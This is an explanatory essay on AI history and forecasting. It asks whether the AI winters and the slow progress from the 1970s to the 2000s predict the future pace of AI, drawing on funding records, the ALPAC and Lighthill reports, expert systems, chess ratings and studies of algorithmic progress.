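# Whether the slow progress of AI from the 1970s to the 2000s predicts its future pace

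## The question and the history needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as using language, recognising objects, solving problems and learning. Its founders named it in 1955, and several of them expected machines to rival people within their own lifetimes. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the results fell far short of those hopes. Twice, funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after it disappointed expectations, and researchers came to call such periods AI winters.

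Forecasters still disagree about what AI's slow progress from the 1970s to the 2000s means. Some take it as evidence that human-level AI is far off, or that the present boom will end as earlier ones did. Others think the slow progress had causes that no longer apply. Human-level AI here means a system able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) or HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) to mean roughly the same thing. Forecasts can differ where the exact definitions of these terms differ.

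### Two arguments from the slow decades

One argument is that AI progress will be slow because it was slow for decades. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, estimated how much of the distance to human-level abilities the field had covered in the previous twenty years. For the areas he knew best, he guessed 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. If other areas were like his, he concluded, "we probably have at least a century to go" at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

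Hanson described this as an outside view calculation. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the case at hand. For example, a homeowner takes the outside view when she expects her kitchen renovation to finish late because most do, whatever her builder says about this one. The forecaster has to choose the set of similar cases, which is called the reference class.

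The other argument is that this boom will end in a bust because earlier ones did. Hanson drew this conclusion in *This AI boom will also bust* and gave some of his reasoning in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. He said that in every boom, enthusiasts point to demonstrations of things machines could not do before. People in the 1960s, he said, were as impressed by the best programs of their day as people in the 2010s were by AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go. Seen from outside, the boom of 2019 looked to him like the others.

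The reference class for this second argument can consist of booms in other technologies. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, which found some 200 booms that needed a large physical buildout, as AI now needs data centres. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust. Another version of the argument concerns forecasters. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

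One common reply is that the slow decades lacked compute, the amount of calculation available to an AI program. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, estimates that individual AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, because shrinking budgets spread the work over more and cheaper machines, which used up the gains in computer efficiency. Another common reply is that the field advanced under other names. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, traces how AI techniques from the 1980s became ordinary features of database software from Oracle and other companies.

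The remaining reply is that the trend has since changed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, lists among its sources an analysis by the research group Epoch AI which found that progress in AI capabilities has sped up. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (2026) raises the question of whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or just larger budgets. How much the acceleration should change a forecast depends partly on the answer.

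### From Dartmouth to December 2026

AI researchers date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested funding for ten men to work for two months. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on some part of the problem in one summer. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

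That sentence concerns what forecasters now call algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give better results from the same compute. Programs also get better when they run on faster machines. The distinction matters because methods and hardware can advance at different speeds. Moravec attributes the slow decades to a shortage of compute, while the founders in 1955 were more worried about the programs.

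IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* follows the rivalry between two approaches that grew out of the field's early years. A rule-based system applies logic to knowledge that people have written down, typically as statements of the form "if this, then that". A learning system is given examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are right. An early learning machine was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell in the 1950s. It had 400 light sensors, which fed about 1,000 artificial "neurons" that produced a single output. The rule-based approach dominated for most of the next half-century.

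Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, partly because they believed a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. By the early to mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and in 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to cut off most of its support. Historians disagree about when, or even whether, the whole field declined. Senator dates the first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980, but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes".

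Expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from interviews with human specialists, revived commercial interest. The best-known success, R1, worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988, and the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain all started large programmes. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about useful, narrow products like these and hardly about human-level AI.

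Older researchers were nervous. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the moderator Drew McDermott described a worst case in which every startup fails, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely. Something close to it began around 1987. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and gave unreliable answers near the limits of their encoded knowledge, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the specialised machines that ran them.

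The 1990s and 2000s were quieter. Grosz (2005) recalled in *Whither AI* that from 1993 to 1995 the euphoria was gone and people in the field still worried about an AI winter. Work continued, and US banks adopted neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, to read handwriting and print on cheques. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google, Facebook and Amazon built search and recommendation systems on techniques from AI research. Methods that learned from data gradually replaced rules written by hand.

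Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012. By then the web supplied plenty of data to learn from, and graphics chips designed for video games supplied cheap compute. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had to sort more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories. A deep network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum. The next year, almost every entrant used neural networks. The transformer followed in 2017. It is the network design behind today's large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text.

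In December 2026, large language models dominate AI research. The public uses them widely as chatbots, and developers increasingly run them as agents that carry out tasks on their own. Companies are spending far more on AI than anyone did in the 1980s, but investors have become alarmed. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in one week of November, its steepest weekly drop since 2020.

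### How to read a median date

Careful forecasts of human-level AI give the probability that it arrives by various years, such as 2040 and 2060, and may also include some chance that it never arrives. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* takes this form, and comes with a tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions and see the probability of AGI by any year they choose. The median date of such a forecast is the year by which the forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The other 50% includes both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never does.

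A forecast can have a distant median and still give a real chance of early arrival. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson uses the example of an average wait of two centuries. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, it would be half a percent. The chance of still waiting after *n* years would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 138 years, the median wait. The chance of arrival within the first twenty years would still be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Hanson thinks a constant yearly chance puts too much weight on early dates, because innovation comes mostly in many small steps and a field that is only halfway there is unlikely to cover the other half in five years.

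The median of a survey is the middle respondent's answer, which is different from the median of one person's forecast. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said in more than 50, so the median answer was 20 to 50 years. The survey shows how much opinions varied but not how unsure each person was, because nobody seems to have asked.

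### Three things called progress

"Progress in AI" may refer to what the systems can do, how much money and attention the field attracts, or how widely people use AI in the economy. These often move together, but one can change without the others, so inferring one from another can be misleading.

Interest in AI can grow faster than its abilities. Senator counted the papers at a leading AI conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Language models did not become 264 times more able in those three years. A capable system can also be of limited use. Some expert systems of the 1980s could diagnose complicated illnesses, but they did little for doctors' productivity because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

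AI's finances and its technology also diverged in 2026. In the week when AI shares slumped, the chipmaker Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Croucher interprets the slump as a judgement on how companies finance AI. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Paul Krugman (2026) calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of the gains to cover their spending.

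A forecaster therefore has to check abilities, money and use each against its own evidence. The argument about pace concerns abilities, while the argument about booms mainly concerns money and bears on human-level AI only if a loss of funding would also slow the research.

The first step is to establish whether funding, the number of people working on AI, or results slowed after 1973 and again after 1987. We also need to know how fast abilities improved in those years, where somebody measured them, and how much AI was in use under other names. There are several ways to forecast from that record. One can extend the past rate in a straight line, measure progress against computing power or research effort instead of calendar years, or treat each year without success as a failed attempt and estimate the chance of success in the next. Any of these forecasts must allow for another bust and account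 for what has happened in the last few years. The next step is to check how accurate earlier forecasts were, to judge how far to trust the people and methods that produced them.

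## Finding out what slowed: money, people or results

AI lost funding three times between the 1960s and the 1990s. American agencies stopped paying for machine translation after 1966, British and American sponsors turned against open-ended AI research in the early 1970s, and the market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Some of the budget records survive, but it is harder to find out whether people also left the field or whether research slowed. The early histories are a poor guide to this because, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, insiders wrote them and organised them around shifts in government funding.

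### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. Its builders had designed it for a small, restricted set of sentences, which it translated well. Over the next decade, the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating real documents.

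In 1964 the three agencies appointed an advisory committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC (1966), estimated that the government had spent some $20 million in ten years, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." Hutchins (1996) reviews its evidence in *ALPAC*. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The committee also printed samples from four recent systems beside the sentences from 1954, and the older sentences were easier to read.

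Hutchins thinks that comparison was unfair, because the newer systems were working on unprepared general text and two of them were still prototypes. He has a point about the newer systems, but the comparison still shows how little the sponsors could have learned from the 1954 demonstration about how systems would handle general text. Hutchins also agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical of the quality.

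The committee also doubted that anyone needed the machines. The government had no vacant posts for translators, and one large translation service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. Machine-aided translation at the Air Force cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The sponsors might have lost interest even if the research had gone somewhat faster.

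The National Academies published year-by-year figures with the report that add up to $19.8 million. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959 but $561,000 in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965, a year before the committee reported. Hutchins believes the true total for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million, since much of the Air Force money probably went on computer equipment. He also lists projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan that had ended by 1964. The committee seems to have completed a decline that had already begun.

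Still, Hutchins says substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, although groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas kept going into the 1970s. Nelson (1967) reported that the committee did not advocate any more spending on machine translation research. The committee did recommend funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right. The rest of AI was growing in these years, so the decline was limited to one branch of the field.

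### ARPA's new rules

In the 1960s, most American money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense. ARPA supported a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and asked for little in return. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

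Congress made this harder with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Department of Defense to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the department had already changed its policies and kept the changes. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, the year of the Lighthill report in Britain. If 1969 is right, American sponsors had begun to tighten their terms before the Lighthill report.

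When DARPA began to demand interim reports and tangible results, funding for the three main universities did not at first "cease or even diminish much," according to the National Research Council. Pressure increased under George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. He wanted every proposal to have milestones and a measure of success, and he complained that AI researchers expected "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon." At the start of the 1970s, the agency's computing office put about 60 percent of its money into basic research and 40 percent into applied work. By the second half of the decade, those shares had roughly reversed.

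The computing office's total budget stayed flat under Heilmeier, and DARPA's overall funding, after inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. Both totals include much besides AI, such as the computing office's spending on the network that led to the internet. So the kind of funding AI's founders had relied on was cut, but the size of the cut is uncertain.

DARPA's speech research shows how loosely funding could follow results. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. They had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words from a small group of speakers, with no background noise. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had agreed beforehand exactly how to test the programs, and some DARPA managers decided the effort had failed. The agency cancelled the planned five-year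 follow-on. IBM and others continued their work, and DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's downturn came from a single report. The Science Research Council, which funded British research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) divided the field into three parts: automation for particular practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He found respectable but disappointing progress in the first two and much less in the bridge. He argued that without a good bridge there was no reason to treat AI as one subject.

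According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council had given Lighthill a fairly strong steer about the findings it expected. Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If so, the decision to cut funding is weak evidence about the pace of research. Lighthill's account of the mood among researchers is more useful, because it fits what others reported and no research council needed it to be true. He wrote that most people working in AI and related fields admitted to a pronounced disappointment with the previous twenty-five years.

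According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities after the report came out in 1973. The report's effect abroad is less clear. The National Research Council says it led the Department of Defense to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics, hurting laboratories that had specialised in it. Haigh doubts that anyone has shown how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused a wider collapse.

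### Did AI have a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh says the first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980, never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, so it had grown roughly 23 percent a year since 1973, during what should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing alone doesn't explain SIGART's growth.

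Some evidence supports Haigh. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared more and more often in English-language books through the decade. Nils Nilsson, who called 1975 to 1985 boom years, accepted that basic research struggled in the 1970s, but he thought the promise of useful applications had kept up overall funding from government and industry.

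These accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different people. A SIGART publication described American AI as a few prominent sites, a larger number of small groups, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. DARPA's changes hurt the prominent sites. Haigh points out that researchers and graduates from those sites were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so people came to remember their bad decade as the whole field's.

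None of his figures measures research effort well, though. Joining an interest group is easy, and many of the new members may have done no AI research, so research need not have tripled when membership did. Conference registrations are closer to the research, but a figure for one year gives no trend. Counts of a phrase in books measure how much people wrote about AI, whether they praised or attacked it. Budgets would be the best guide if anyone had separated AI from the rest of computing. I think it would be wrong to call this a general collapse, but there was some reason for gloom.

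The gloom was about results. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a new student in 1974. When Hillis joined it a few years later, the researchers had plenty of new methods, but these did not seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. One explanation came from the new theory of computational complexity. In the 1970s researchers applied it to AI's central problems, such as planning, game playing and reasoning, and found that most were NP-complete or harder. For an NP-complete problem, the time taken by any known method that always finds the exact answer can grow explosively with the size of the problem. A program that could plan with five objects might therefore take too long to be useful with fifty.

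AI was probably gaining researchers in the 1970s while its methods ran into problems, so the decade is a poor example of what happens to progress when researchers leave.

### The course of a boom

AI's booms began when researchers got a program to do something impressive in a small, carefully chosen setting and promised a few wealthy sponsors that larger versions would follow. The sponsors funded the work, then withdrew when the methods failed outside that setting. Haigh gives three reasons why the withdrawals did so much damage: the early work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed expensive computers, and it produced little that a wider range of customers would buy.

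The most famous demonstration was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. It obeyed typed commands to move coloured blocks on a simulated table, and answered questions about the blocks and its own actions. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later admitted carefully scripting the published dialogue. The program had never worked reliably, even when dealing only with the blocks.

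Expert systems looked like a way round this problem because they were meant for narrow settings. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed the medical rules and kept the part of the program that drew conclusions from rules. Other people could load this "shell" with rules for a different field. A knowledge engineer would interview an expert, draft rules, run them on test cases, trace each mistake to the rules that caused it, and correct them with the expert.

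The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) showed that expert systems had commercial value with its R1 program, also known as XCON. Its first version had only 480 rules, and it cut months from the delivery of DEC's computers. Few other systems were worth as much. DuPont used about 100, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year, a quarter of what XCON was saving DEC.

Fear of Japanese competition led other governments to fund AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington invested heavily in expert systems. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpieces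 were a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved.

The National Research Council gives these figures for US federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars. The last column is the difference between its totals with and without Strategic Computing.

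| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Strategic Computing's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 49 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 63 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 116 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 92 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 115 |

Federal spending on AI grew about two and a half times in four years, and most of the increase went to applied work. Senator cites typical estimates that put commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985, roughly six times the federal total for that year. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, remembered that a new one seemed to form every week.

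### Why the expert systems failed

Customers had bought expert systems to save on scarce specialists, then found they needed a new kind of specialist to maintain the rules. Whenever DEC changed its products, someone had to update XCON. By 1989, Haigh reports, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their infrastructure. DEC could afford this, but few other companies could, especially since the boom had driven up the wages of people who knew AI.

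The suppliers had also misjudged what customers wanted, which was a finished product for their own trade. Senator explains that most of the cost of an expert system lay in gathering the rules, and a shell came without any. The specialised machines that lost out to cheaper computers were workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Makers of ordinary workstations, such as Sun, had many more customers.

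Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and startups with close ties to universities sold both. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Startups, hype and academic origins therefore don't explain why expert systems failed. The upkeep and the shortage of skills explain it better.

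Some researchers thought more knowledge would fix the brittleness. Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out in the 1980s to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. Lenat expected the first stage to take about 2,000 person-years. The project outlasted its original sponsor and accumulated 30 million rules, but it never achieved what Lenat had hoped. The work continued for decades, so it is hard to blame that shortfall on an AI winter.

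Strategic Computing followed the same course as the commercial market. Its speech research did well, but DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards powerful computers for scientific calculation. In *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, Galanos describes DARPA's unreleased 1989 plan for a second phase, which replaced the words "machine intelligence" with "software".

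### How much of McDermott's warning came true

In 1984, Drew McDermott sketched a worst case for AI five years ahead, called an "AI winter" after nuclear winter. In this scenario, Strategic Computing collapsed because the autonomous vehicles did not work, Japan's government got out of computing, startups failed, large companies lost interest, and funding vanished.

Haigh overstates the collapse in writing that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was taking place "just as described." McDermott was right about the vehicles and about researchers renaming their projects, but several of the best-known startups lasted for years. By Senator's account, the Carnegie Group survived until a British firm bought it in 1998, and Teknowledge operated into the 2000s. The National Research Council cites estimates from the late 1990s of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use and a North American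 market of about $250 million a year.

Federal funding was still rising in 1988, a year after the AI winter is usually said to have begun (see the table above). The trend after that is less certain, because no comparable series covers the 1990s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its remaining basic research on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But that budget also paid for other computing research, and DARPA had AI projects in other programmes, one of which received about $60 million in 1995.

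### How long the second downturn lasted

The conventional dates for the downturn are 1987 to 1993. Senator puts its end in the mid-1990s, while Haigh thinks it lasted two decades. Haigh relies partly on the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English books, which by 2010 had fallen to less than a third of its peak and was still falling. He adds that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010.

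Both facts reflect AI's reputation more than the amount of research. Many people worked on machine learning and pattern recognition in those years without calling it AI, and prizes tend to come long after the work. Publication counts measure research a little more directly, but the available ones are small. By Senator's count, the main American conference on deployed AI applications had 30 papers in 1989 and between 16 and 18 a year from 1993 to 1996. Over the same period, expert systems disappeared from paper titles at its sister research conference. These changes show that one method went out of fashion, and perhaps that fewer companies were deploying AI, but not that research as a whole shrank.

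Other measures went up. The number of AI-related patents issued in the US rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes to the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Universities were also teaching more AI. An ACM task force made AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science in 1988, and the ACM's 1991 model curriculum included it for all students.

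The downturn may also have been mainly American and British. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Japanese companies also stayed in the field. Seven of the twenty largest holders of American AI patents from 1976 to 1997 were Japanese, and Hitachi was second only to IBM. Haigh warns that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, and that his own account of the slump may therefore need revising.

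It seems most likely that AI's commercial market and prestige fell a long way, that American research funding fell later and by less, and that the number of people working in the field fell least, if at all. AI's reputation took about twenty years to recover, and funding probably recovered sooner.

### What a forecaster can take from the record

These downturns provide very few cases for a reference class, and historians count them differently. The conventional dates give two winters of about six years each, which together covered 12 of the 54 years from 1956 to 2010. Haigh counts one, which covered about 20 of those years. Machine translation adds another case if a bust in a single branch counts. The cases also aren't independent. The same agency paid for much of the work before each of the two general downturns, and researchers in both periods relied mainly on hand-coded rules and logic.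 Because these methods were closely related, their failures are weaker evidence about a new method than failures of unrelated methods would be.

If a shortage of money or people had been the main thing slowing AI, the field should have advanced quickly when it had plenty of both. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, and federal funding more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, yet the methods of those years still failed outside narrow settings. A forecaster who expects faster progress now because AI is better funded needs to explain why more money helped so little then. One possible explanation is the shortage of computing power that Moravec described, which he estimated lasted through both the booms and the busts.

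## Measuring how fast abilities improved in the slow decades

Budgets and membership lists show how much effort went into AI, but not how much better the programs became. To measure improvement, we need tasks on which programs were tested in much the same way for decades. Chess has the longest such record, and there are shorter ones for logic and optimisation programs and for speech recognition. Most of these records show steady and often fast improvement. The abilities AI's founders cared about most, such as understanding language and having common sense, have much poorer records, which show little improvement.

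### Forty years of computer chess

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,882 for the highest rating any human has reached. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points from a game, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. A player rated *d* points lower than the opponent can expect a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is 36 percent for a difference of 100, 24 percent for 200 and 9 percent for 400.

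Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rates the best chess program at about 800 in 1956 and at over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This is a gain of about 1,900 rating points in 41 years, or about 46 a year. A program that improved by that much in a year would score about 57 percent of the possible points in games against the previous year's version.

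The early ratings are uncertain. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources for them, and another unsourced chart puts a machine at over 1,000 in about 1950. But starting from 1,000 in 1956 would only lower the rate to 41 points a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiled a separate history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a rate of 37.6 points a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found about 50 points a year over four decades, with smooth progress from the 1960s until about 2008. The chess record shows no slowdown during either of the supposed AI winters.

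A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and estimates how good each resulting position is. The number of positions grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. According to Moravec, chess machines in 1997 explored about ten million times as many sequences of moves as those in 1956. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second.

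Moravec thinks most AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990. He calls chess the major visible exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. We therefore can't use the chess record to measure how fast the rest of AI was improving.

### Faster machines or better programs?

The cleanest way to measure what hardware contributed is to keep the program the same and change only how far it can search. One of the designers of the chess program BELLE did this in the 1970s by playing versions of it against each other. Grace reports that each additional level of search added about 200 rating points to versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less to versions rated higher. Searching one level deeper took about six times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed added about 257 points in that range. Deep Blue's designers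 planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase.

A ten-million-fold increase in search is seven tenfold increases, which at 200 points each would account for 1,400 of the 1,900 points gained by 1997, or nearly three quarters. Hardware's share was probably smaller, because deeper search helped less as programs got stronger and because better programming supplied some of the added speed.

Thompson and colleagues attribute more of the progress to computing power, which explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings in their data. But programs and computers improved together over those six decades, so a program with more computing power usually also had better methods. The 88 percent therefore includes some of the effect of better methods. Grace considers the estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

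Old chess programs still run, so hobbyists have been able to measure how much hardware and software each contributed to progress. In *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, a chess-forum member compared programs and hardware from different years. From 1987 to 2002, faster hardware added 450 rating points and better software added 350. From 2002 to 2017, hardware added 170 and software 900. If these figures are about right, hardware mattered somewhat more than software late in the slow decades and much less afterwards.

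*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, at reduced speeds and found that it would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. So desktop computers were fast enough to match the world champion three years before an IBM supercomputer beat him, but nobody yet knew how to write the program. The modern program's advantage shrinks on even older machines, because no method can do much with very little computing power.

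Hardware and software gains are also hard to separate, because programmers write for the machines they have. A new program may be better partly because it makes good use of a large memory that older computers lacked. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running an old and a new program on both old and new hardware to measure how much of the improvement comes from adapting to newer machines.

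### Grace's six domains

Grace did her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. To learn how algorithms improve, she gathered existing records from six areas: logic solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (finding the best plan or schedule) and machine learning. Where she could, she subtracted the approximate contribution of faster hardware from the total improvement. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from hardware, so algorithms supplied roughly a third to a half of the total.

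| Task | Typical improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year | four decades |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year | three decades |
| Factoring | record grew by 5.5 digits a year | two decades |
| Mixed integer programming | speed roughly doubled each year on the same hardware | 1991–2007 |
| Logic solvers | 5–15 percent a year in competitions | 2007–2011 |

Mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send to each depot. CPLEX's developers tested most versions of this commercial program on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. If its speed doubled every year, better methods alone would have made the program tens of thousands of times faster between 1991 and 2007.

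The logic solvers in the study work on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. They look for a way to set a list of statements to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. SAT is NP-complete, the property that made AI's central problems look discouraging in the 1970s. Researchers still made much progress on it, because many practical problems are much easier than the worst cases. One test problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, though the hardware used is unclear. Another still could not be solved within the time limit in 2008.

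Grace warns that her sample probably makes progress look faster than it was. People tend to keep records for tasks that are easy to measure, and to publicise the records that improved most. The record for that first SAT problem comes from a researcher who chose his examples to show how fast solvers had improved. The competition results are more trustworthy because the organisers collected them without knowing how much progress there would be.

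That bias should make us wary of broader claims. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the US president's science advisers, who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Grace's figures support that claim for a few tasks but not in general. Most of her series also start in the late 1980s or later, so almost all the evidence of steady progress in the 1970s comes from chess.

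### Speech and text

Speech recognition improved at least as much as computer chess, but its progress is harder to measure because researchers kept moving to more difficult tests. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's HARPY could recognise about 1,000 words from a few speakers. In 1987 another Carnegie Mellon program, Sphinx, recognised continuous speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that by the late 1990s dictation programs had vocabularies so large that users no longer noticed a limit.

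Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. It took longer, but the eventual systems cost far less than he had expected. In the early 1970s many researchers thought they would first need AI breakthroughs that let a program use its knowledge of grammar and meaning to work out what it had heard. The programs that succeeded relied on statistics instead. They learned from recordings how likely each sound was to belong to each word, and how likely each word was to follow the ones before it. Huang and colleagues credit this approach, along with more data and computing power, for most of the progress.

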